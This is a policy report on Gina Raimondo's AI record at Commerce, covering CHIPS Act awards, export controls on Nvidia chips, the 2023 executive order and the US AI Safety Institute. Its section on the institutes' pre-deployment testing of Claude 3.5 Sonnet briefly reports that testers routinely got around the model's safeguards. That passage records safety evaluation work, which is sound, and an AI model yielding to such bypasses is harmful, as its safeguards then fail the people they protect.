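# Gina Raimondo as US Commerce Secretary and her approach to AI safety, 2021 to 2025

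## What power over AI did Raimondo have as Commerce Secretary?

Gina Raimondo (born 1971) is an American politician and former venture capitalist who served as US Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden. She grew up in Rhode Island, where her father lost his job at 56 when the watchmaker Bulova moved its work to China. After Harvard, a doctorate at Oxford and a law degree at Yale, she co-founded Point Judith Capital, Rhode Island's first venture capital firm. She was elected state treasurer in 2010 and governor in 2014. The Senate confirmed her as Commerce Secretary 84 to 15 in March 2021, and she served until Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025. Howard Lutnick succeeded her.

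The Department of Commerce handles the census, weather forecasts, patents, technical standards and export licences, among other duties, but no federal law put it in charge of artificial intelligence. Raimondo oversaw three parts of the department whose ordinary work related to AI, each with a different kind of power. From October 2023, a presidential order also gave her staff a long list of AI tasks.

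### What each part of Commerce could compel

Raimondo's strongest legal power over AI came through her department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company that ships a controlled chip without a licence risks a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the sale, whichever is greater. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Raimondo's department used these powers to stop American firms from selling particular AI chips to China, without needing a new act of Congress. The same law did not let her tell American developers how to test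 an AI model before releasing it in the United States.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has almost no power to compel companies. It develops measurements and technical standards, most of them voluntary, and does not issue licences or fines. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system can do, is also voluntary. A NIST standard can become binding when a regulator writes it into a rule or a government buyer writes it into a contract, but NIST cannot make either of them do so. In November 2023, Raimondo set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST, where it could use NIST's expertise but had no more power than NIST did.

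The third instrument was funding from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act), which gave Commerce billions of dollars to award to companies that make semiconductors in the United States. Applying was voluntary, but recipients had to accept conditions. For example, they may not, for ten years, expand production in China or Russia of chips more advanced than 28 nanometres, a fairly old generation. Commerce also reimburses companies in stages, as they reach construction milestones, so it can withhold later payments. The funding gave Commerce leverage over chipmakers but not over the companies that build AI models, which were not asking for subsidies.

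Raimondo ran all three, but she did not make every decision. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications alongside Commerce and vote with it on additions to the Entity List. The Commerce Secretary chairs the cabinet-level board that hears disputes over licences, but the president has the final say. Congress set the size of the CHIPS fund and NIST's annual budget. Raimondo had the most discretion over which companies got subsidies, how much they got, and on what terms. She could also choose where to house the government's testing of AI models and how hard to press companies to take part.

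### The CHIPS Act

Congress authorised the subsidy programme in a defence bill that became law in January 2021, two months before Raimondo took office, but provided no money. She spent much of the next year and a half urging Congress to fund it, arguing that a worldwide chip shortage had exposed a threat to the economy and national security. The Senate passed the CHIPS Act by 64 votes to 33 in July 2022, the House then passed it by 243 to 187, and Biden signed it on 9 August.

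Congress appropriated $52.7 billion in the act. (The often-quoted figure of $280 billion includes research programmes that the act authorised but did not fund.) Commerce received $39 billion for building and expanding factories and $11 billion for research and development, and the rest went to other agencies. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25% of their capital costs without Raimondo's approval.

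The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that the American share of world chip fabrication capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, which worried legislators. In February 2024 Raimondo said, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, that the United States made none of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced of the chips that compute rather than store data. She pointed out that American firms designed the processors that train AI systems but had them made abroad, and that training a single frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) took tens of thousands of them. She then set a target of making roughly 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030, and people have measured the programme against it since.

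The same speech is the best account of how she used her discretion. Commerce had received more than 600 statements of interest. Leading-edge companies alone had asked for more than $70 billion, while Commerce planned to spend about $28 billion on leading-edge manufacturing. Raimondo said she told chief executives who asked for billions that they would "be lucky" to get half, and then offered them less than half. She also turned away worthy projects that would open after 2030. That choice favoured large firms that were already building over slower and possibly cheaper plans.

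She told the same audience that Commerce had set the programme up "in record time", which is hard to reconcile with the dates. Commerce opened applications in February 2023, signed its first preliminary agreement that December and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after Biden signed the act. According to the Congressional Research Service, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC both pushed back American factories while they waited, and TSMC named uncertainty about the subsidy as one reason. It is reasonable for a department handing billions to private companies to check them first, but the delay was politically damaging. Of the 19 companies that won final awards, 18 got them after the November 2024 election, including five in Raimondo's last two weeks in office.

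By the end of January 2025 Commerce had committed up to $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans to 40 projects. About 59% of the direct funding went to leading-edge logic and another 20% to leading-edge memory. These were the four largest packages, counting loans:

| Company | Total (up to) | Final award |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | 15 November 2024 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | 26 November 2024 |
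| Micron | $6.2 billion | 10 December 2024 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | 20 December 2024 |

Most of Raimondo's CHIPS Act awards remained in place after she left office. Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the act, but as of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or cut. The big change was at Intel, where the government converted its funding into a 9.9% ownership stake in August 2025 and released the company from the project milestones Raimondo's team had negotiated. A dozen smaller companies that signed preliminary agreements while she was secretary still had no final award in June 2026.

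### The 20% aim in 2026

Forecasts tend to support Raimondo's figure. *US on track for 22% of advanced node manufacturing by 2030* (2025) reported an estimate by the market research firm TrendForce that the United States would have 22% of advanced manufacturing capacity by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* projects 28% for logic chips below 10 nanometres, in a study that runs to 2032. The association lobbies for chipmakers. Both forecasts also include older generations of chip than "leading-edge" normally means, so they do not quite measure the same thing as Raimondo's figure.

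Progress on the factories is more mixed. TSMC is furthest along. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that its first Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips at a profit, and that equipment was due to enter the second plant in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. On 4 December 2026 the company broke ground on a fifth plant and added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already pledged to the United States, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026). Samsung originally meant to start production in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, but *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (권, 2026) reported in August that the company now expected to start in November or December 2026. Intel is making its own PC processors on an advanced process but has few outside customers, and it has delayed its Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030.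 Micron makes memory, so its factories don't count towards the 20%.

The aim therefore looks reachable, but it depends heavily on one Taiwanese company keeping to its schedule. A lack of skilled workers could cause delays. *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays* (Hsiao, 2026) described a shortage that could approach 157,000 workers by 2030. If the country does reach 20%, Raimondo's subsidies will be only part of the explanation. When TSMC moved its second Arizona plant forward from 2028 to 2027, one of its executives credited demand for AI, while Trump credits tariffs. Congress has since raised the tax credit to 35%, and the federal government has shifted from subsidising chip factories towards supporting a wider range of AI computing, as *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes.

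### The 2023 AI executive order

None of this gave Raimondo much say over AI models. She gained that on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). Through an executive order, a president can direct government departments to use powers that Congress has already granted, but cannot create new powers or appropriate money, and the next president can cancel the order. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the order became the closest thing the country had to one. TIME, which put Raimondo on its 2024 list of the most influential people in AI, wrote that the order "effectively makes Raimondo's department central to U.S. policy on the technology."

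The main tasks for Commerce were these:

- collect reports from developers of the most powerful models, including safety test results, under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence;
- make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could assist cyberattacks;
- write guidance on testing AI models and managing their risks;
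- identify ways to label AI-generated content and trace where it came from;
- study the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download;
- explain how patent law applies to inventions made with AI's help;
- plan American work on international AI standards.

Only the first two could bind a company. For the cloud rule, the president delegated some of his own authority to her. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that he had authorised the Commerce Secretary "to employ all powers granted to the President by IEEPA", the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 and had not finished it when Raimondo left. Most of the other work produced reports and voluntary guidance, which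 the department completed quickly. Its October 2024 release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, listed published frameworks for managing model risks, a finished report on open weights, new patent guidance and a final report on labelling AI content. In that release Raimondo said Biden had told her to "pull every lever to keep pace with rapid advancements in AI", though most of the powers he could give her over models were advisory.

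Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day Raimondo left office, and the White House formally notified Congress in March (*House Document 119-28*, 2025). A second Trump order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's (Federal Register, 31 January 2025). The revocation did not affect the export control statute or the CHIPS Act, because Congress had passed them. Commerce's central role in AI policy had depended on the president, and later presidential orders changed it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the department to evaluate state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). But the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the lead on the release of frontier models to the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, who need only consult Commerce.

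### Timeline of AI decisions under Raimondo

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues its first broad controls on AI chips for China |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework |
| February 2023 | Commerce opens applications for CHIPS Act factory subsidies |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the chip controls |
| 1 November 2023 | Raimondo announces AISI during the UK's AI Safety Summit |
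| 29 January 2024 | Commerce proposes the cloud reporting rule |
| 8 February 2024 | Raimondo announces the AISI consortium |
| 1 April 2024 | The United States and Britain agree to cooperate on testing AI models |
| 29 August 2024 | AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 9 September 2024 | BIS proposes the reporting rule for developers of powerful models |
| 20 November 2024 | Raimondo opens the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
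| 2 December 2024 | BIS extends the chip controls again |
| 13 January 2025 | BIS announces worldwide licensing rules for AI chips |

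## How did she justify and use export controls on AI chips?

Raimondo presented the chip controls as a limited national security measure, meant to keep the most capable AI chips away from the Chinese military while letting American companies keep selling China most other technology. Her department issued four main rules on that basis between October 2022 and January 2025. Each rule went further than the last, largely because Chinese buyers and American sellers kept finding ways around the previous one.

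### October 2022: controls on a whole country

Commerce had long restricted sales to particular Chinese organisations by putting them on the Entity List. That only works if the seller can tell who will use a chip and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argued that this was getting harder to tell because China was removing the barriers between its civilian and military research. The new rule therefore covered a type of chip rather than a list of buyers. Anyone exporting one to China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

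BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and run AI surveillance of its own citizens. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, since withholding chips would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make them. BIS brought all the restrictions into force within two weeks and took public comments afterwards.

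### A worked example: Nvidia's A800

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so slow links ought to be a handicap.

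Nvidia lists its A100, then a standard chip for training AI, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a link speed of 600 GB/s. Since 312 times 16 is 4,992, the A100 met both tests. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a guide for server buyers, the only difference was the link speed, which Nvidia had cut to 400 GB/s.

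| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score (312 × 16) | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Transfer rate | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Needs a licence under the 2022 rule (4,800 and 600 GB/s)? | Yes | No |
| Needs a licence under the 2023 rule (4,800 alone)? | Yes | Yes |

So a Chinese company could legally buy a chip with the same computing power as the banned one. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that BIS had put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how easily chipmakers could adjust it.

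### October 2023: closing the gap

In 2023, a year after its earlier controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips below its performance threshold offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the test of how fast a chip transfers data to other chips, so a data-centre chip with a total processing performance score of 4,800 needed an export licence even if its connections were slow. Lenovo withdrew Nvidia's A800 chip within days.

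BIS also tried to prevent companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia had divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have scored 1,664, far below 4,800, and a buyer could have ordered three times as many. The new rule therefore also covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area, was at least 5.92. The A100's density is about 6. For a middle tier of weaker chips, exporters only had to notify the government and wait 25 days for any objection.

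The other gap was geographical. BIS had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. BIS did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips over the internet, but it asked cloud companies for comments on the practice.

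Raimondo made her best-known remark on the subject on 2 December 2023 at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual defence conference in California, where she criticised Nvidia for designing chips around the rules. Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, quoted her warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" and it still enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia's A800 was just under one such line, the 600 GB/s threshold.

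Raimondo did not carry out the threat. The rule that restricted the A800 had come a year after the first rule, and by the time she spoke, Nvidia had designed three more chips for China. One of them, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the middle tier of controls began for a chip of its density. Her department never restricted it. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Nvidia at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion.

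### December 2024: memory

The first two rules focused on processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. China could still buy HBM in bulk, and Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, got most of its supply from Samsung. The rule of 2 December 2024 banned sales of advanced HBM to China. BIS extended the ban to Samsung and its Korean rival SK Hynix through the "foreign direct product rule", which can require an American licence for goods made abroad with American equipment.

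BIS also restricted more chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It did not restrict the H20, because the chip's memory is permanently attached to a processor that was still legal to export. A week later, China opened an anti-monopoly investigation into Nvidia. Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, saw this as retaliation.

Despite earlier export controls, Huawei had used shell companies to get AI chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. In Raimondo's last week, BIS told chip factories to presume that advanced processors from unapproved designers were restricted AI chips. The rule remained in force after she left office, and in November 2026 the Trump administration made the presumption harder to overcome, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

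### January 2025: the diffusion rule

Raimondo's last big rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, applied to nearly the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips freely. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China stayed shut out. The rule also introduced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries, while keeping most of the world's AI data centres in America and allied states.

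The rule never came into operation. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Her case for the controls

In August 2023, at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Raimondo gave her clearest account of which exports to restrict. Jennings, in *US-China tech war*, reported that she wanted "narrow" curbs on "chokepoint" technologies that the Chinese military could use, while still letting American companies sell "commodity" technology. If the controls were too broad, she said, American firms would lose revenue and China would buy the same products elsewhere.

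At the Reagan forum that December she was much blunter, saying that some chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" with her about lost sales. "Such is life," she told them. "Protecting our national security matters more than short-term revenue." This was compatible with her earlier speech, since she treated lost revenue as a reason not to ban products that China could get anyway, but not as a reason to sell it something dangerous.

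Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* quotes more of the speech, including her claim that AI chips in the wrong hands were "as deadly as any weapon that we could provide". She wanted to ban classes of technology for whole countries, because going after one company at a time had become a game of "whack-a-mole". The controls could therefore cover a narrow range of technology but apply to a very broad range of buyers. She also said they would fail if allies sold China what America withheld.

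Raimondo spent most of the speech asking for more money for BIS. Its budget was $200 million, the same as ten years earlier and about the price, she said, of "a few fighter jets". Her complaint was fair. According to CSIS, the bureau had a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. CSIS also cites reporting on at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each handled deals worth more than $100 million, over half the bureau's annual budget. Fines were not much of a deterrent either, since the largest in the bureau's history was $300 million and China's AI chip market was worth tens of billions a year.

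### Did she change her mind?

A year after the Reagan speech, Raimondo seemed to dismiss export controls altogether. She told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo*). In the same interview, she also said, "The only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them" (Tom's Hardware, *Holding back China's chipmaking progress is a fool’s errand*).

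Her actions that month suggest she had not given up on controls. Her department had issued the HBM rule three weeks earlier and would issue the diffusion rule, the broadest of the four, three weeks later. On 7 December she said publicly that she was telling her staff to "buckle up" and expect to work until midnight on 19 January.

She probably had two aims. One was to deny China particular technologies with military uses, which export controls are suited to doing. The other was to keep the United States ahead in general, which depends much more on what Americans build. Even in December 2023, days after the Reagan speech, she told NPR that the United States supported China's growth if it played by the rules, as reported in Michigan Public's *The U.S. supports China's growth if it 'plays by the rules'* (2023).

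But this doesn't fully resolve the contradiction. At the Reagan forum she had justified withholding America's most advanced technology by saying of the Chinese that "we cannot let them catch up". By December 2024 she was looking mainly to subsidies and innovation to keep America ahead, so her aims may have stayed the same while her confidence in controls fell. She also had a reason to promote the CHIPS Act at the time, because the president-elect had called it a bad deal.

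In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, published after she left office, Raimondo called export controls the hardest part of her job. She said they had to be "precision strikes" covering only the most sophisticated chips and chipmaking equipment, where America was ahead. Everywhere else, she wanted the world to run on "American AI rails", meaning American data centres, models and chips. This position is close to what she said in August 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the diffusion rule, which would have limited sales of those same chips to most countries.

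### Loopholes and industry influence

Some critics thought the controls were too weak. Two days after the December 2024 rule, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), sent Raimondo a letter. He welcomed the memory controls and the listing of some Huawei factories, then complained that:

- SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, faced a different licensing policy at each of three sites;
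- two firms in Huawei's network could still buy certain American technology;
- CXMT, a Chinese company preparing to make HBM, was not on the Entity List at all;
- a new exception let some Chinese factories keep buying equipment;
- American firms could still supply restricted factories that a bridge or tunnel connected to unrestricted ones.

Moolenaar saw no national security justification for any of this. He wrote that it seemed to confirm press reports of industry influence over BIS, and he asked the department to preserve its records for the next administration.

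Allen's report supports much of the technical criticism. He thought omitting CXMT was a serious gap and cited an unconfirmed report that Japan, whose companies sell CXMT equipment, had argued against listing it. The exception for some factories treated one of them more strictly than before, but he expected companies to abuse it. However, the other CSIS paper describes the December rule as closing a gap involving connected factories, by making exporters check for such links before they sell.

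The charge of industry influence is harder to judge. Government sources told CSIS that Commerce was more receptive to exporters than other departments were. BIS could also issue advisory opinions, mostly in private and without consulting those departments, and industry sources said these had greatly expanded legal sales of equipment to China. This suggests that Commerce was sympathetic to the companies it regulated, but not that they dictated the rule. Three days after Moolenaar's letter, Raimondo gave another reason for compromise, saying she had to make sure China could not buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe. That might account for CXMT, but it doesn't explain why her department let firms in Huawei's network keep buying American technology.

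Allen's main criticism was that BIS was too slow. News that it might restrict HBM appeared in July 2024, Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, and the rule came in December. BIS had acknowledged this risk in 2023, when companies complained of too little notice before the first rule and it answered that a six-month delay would have let China stockpile equipment and parts.

### Did the controls work?

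Nvidia made the opposite objection, that controls would push China into building its own industry. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, warned of "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". After the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a similar warning from a constituent. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was keeping the controls as focused as it could.

This argument has some merit. TechNode reported that in December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said Huawei's latest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. But China was trying to replace American chips anyway. SMIC was making fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, before Raimondo's first rule, and in 2024 the Chinese government reportedly told companies to buy fewer Nvidia products while Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 there. Selling China more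 chips might have slowed Huawei, but it probably wouldn't have stopped it.

The evidence that the controls limited China's computing power is fairly good. CSIS found that SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month but could not get beyond the low tens of thousands. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The shortage persisted into November 2026, when Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, and noted that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

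The controls' effect on Chinese models is much less impressive. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Raimondo had said at the Reagan forum that America was "a couple of years ahead", but she was talking about technology in general, so the figures are not directly comparable. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, three months is a small lead for a policy meant to stop China from catching up. Part of the explanation may be that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, which doesn't require smuggled chips. These comparisons don't show whether the controls held back the Chinese military, which was their stated purpose.

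Raimondo was not solely responsible for the state of chip controls in 2026. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and agreed in December to sales of the more powerful H200. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China. This estimate is reported second-hand and does not separate chips that arrived during Raimondo's tenure from those that arrived later.

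Responsibility for remote access is easier to divide between Raimondo and her successor, Howard Lutnick. BIS knew by October 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. When Raimondo left office 15 months later, the only measures against this were an unfinished reporting rule and the diffusion rule. Lutnick's department dropped the diffusion rule and did not act until November 2026, 22 months after she left. BIS then began requiring licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), published the day BIS released that rule, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell blamed Lutnick for refusing to close a "well-known loophole". She was right about the delay, but the loophole already existed when he took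 office.

### Competing and cooperating

In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, an essay published in TIME on 1 October, Raimondo (2026) still argued that America needed to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on the risks. She had made a related point at the Reagan forum, where she said that talking to China could help stabilise relations.

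She spoke about cooperation again on 13 October at a Bloomberg conference in New Delhi. According to 凤凰网's *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026), a Chinese news report, she said that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone and that governments needed common standards. She said she was not asking anyone to slow AI down, only to make sure workers in every country kept up with it.

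## What did she build at the US AI Safety Institute, and what became of it?

Raimondo built a small government office that tested AI models before their release, with the permission of the companies that made them. It took a year to publish its first results, and she left office two months later. The Trump administration has since renamed it twice and changed some of its aims, but the testing agreements survived.

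### Why she put it in NIST

Raimondo announced AISI in November 2023 at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she warned that people might misuse the most advanced AI and that the systems "may not operate as we intend". The institute would help develop standards for safety and testing, and provide places to test models for known and new risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added standards for authenticating AI-generated content to the institute's planned work.

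Raimondo said she chose NIST for its long record of developing standards. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) that research, testing and guidance had to inform one another because so many scientific questions were open, and that NIST had combined them successfully before. NIST was also already part of Raimondo's department, so she could open the institute without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

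The same choice made the institute weak, because it could not demand access to a model, it depended on the budget Congress gave NIST, and no law of its own protected it from the next secretary. By November 2026 its successor received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The $10 million was also a twentieth of the export control budget that Raimondo had complained about. Kelly had already said in July 2024 that AI safety needed far more resources to keep pace with AI development.

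### Staff and outside help

In February 2024, Raimondo appointed Kelly and named Elham Tabassi chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House, where she had been a driving force behind the 2023 AI executive order. Tabassi had led work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

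Cooper (2024) reported in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* that Paul Christiano became head of AI safety in April, responsible for testing models for national security risks. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers like him could earn far more in the private sector, so hiring him was an achievement for a new government office. The institute also opened a base in San Francisco, partly to recruit.

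In February 2024, Raimondo launched a consortium to give the institute expertise it could not hire. By June it had more than 280 members, according to Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*. They included AI developers, universities, civil society groups and companies in fields such as health care and finance. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman and Pfizer sent people to the launch discussion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s AI Roundtable Following Launch of First-Ever Consortium*. Working groups covered subjects such as measuring what models can do and red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Kelly wanted the members to improve the institute's tests and guidance and then use them. The consortium provided expert help at low cost, but it also let companies shape advice meant for them.

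### The UK agreement and the strategic vision

At Bletchley Park, Raimondo had promised a formal partnership with Britain's new AI Safety Institute. She signed the agreement on 1 April 2024 with Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and said at the signing that "we aren't running away from these concerns – we're running at them". Under the agreement, the two institutes would develop tests together and keep their guidance as closely aligned as possible.

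In May she released a strategic vision for AISI, resting on two principles: that beneficial AI depends on safety, and that safety depends on science. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists three goals:

- advance the science of AI safety;
- demonstrate and spread safe practices;
- support institutions and coordination around AI safety.

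These are so broad that it would be hard to tell whether the institute had met them. Kelly was more concrete in her June presentation to NIST advisers. She said the institute would start with capabilities that could threaten national security, and that it would also give developers feedback and research how models work internally.

In July 2024 the institute published a draft guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models, for example to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, all voluntary.

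### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

That same month Kelly told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on testing. The institute announced its first formal agreements on 29 August, with only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The agreements announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would also research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements.

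The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). If a model did badly, the institute could tell the company and recommend changes, but it could not delay the release or insist on a fix. That November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said testing should be mandatory, although governments would need to be careful about how they did it, TIME reported.

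### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint test with Britain covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that the institutes had the model for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before its public release on 22 October 2024. They published the results four weeks later, on 19 November.

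The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Some were multiple-choice questions. In others the model worked as an agent, carrying out a task in steps. It proposed a command, the testers' software ran it in an isolated environment and returned the result, and the model chose its next step. Before the full tests, staff tried out a practice set and fixed any problems that might have hidden what the model could do.

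The institutes gave the same tasks to the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, to see how much the new model added to what was already available. These were the main figures:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" level cybersecurity tasks | UK | 36% | 29% |
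| Improving other AI models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. On the American cybersecurity test, the new model solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the model that scored 35%. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculates the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, roughly three times the gap between the models.

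In biology, the model on its own scored well below human experts on most of the questions about practical research. When the American testers gave it software for analysing biological data, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

Both institutes also found that users could routinely get around the safeguards they tested, which was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

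The technical report warned readers not to treat any of this as evidence of whether the model was safe to release. It said longer access and more resources would support firmer conclusions. The warning was reasonable, but it meant that a model could not fail the evaluation.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the findings raised "alarming questions" and showed the importance of the institute's work. The findings do show that government testers could learn something useful quickly. It is less clear whether the testing made Claude safer, because NIST's summary does not mention any change Anthropic made in response. The two institutes tested a second model, OpenAI's o1, before its release in December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

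### The international network and TRAINS

On 20 November 2024 Raimondo opened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. TIME listed the network's members as the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, plus the European Commission. The United States was the first chair. The members chose to prioritize the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessments for advanced systems.

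The network started modestly. Governments and other funders committed over $11 million for research, including $3.8 million from the US Agency for International Development, according to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes had also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks in October and November, mainly to learn how to run a test together. NIST acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between strong models.

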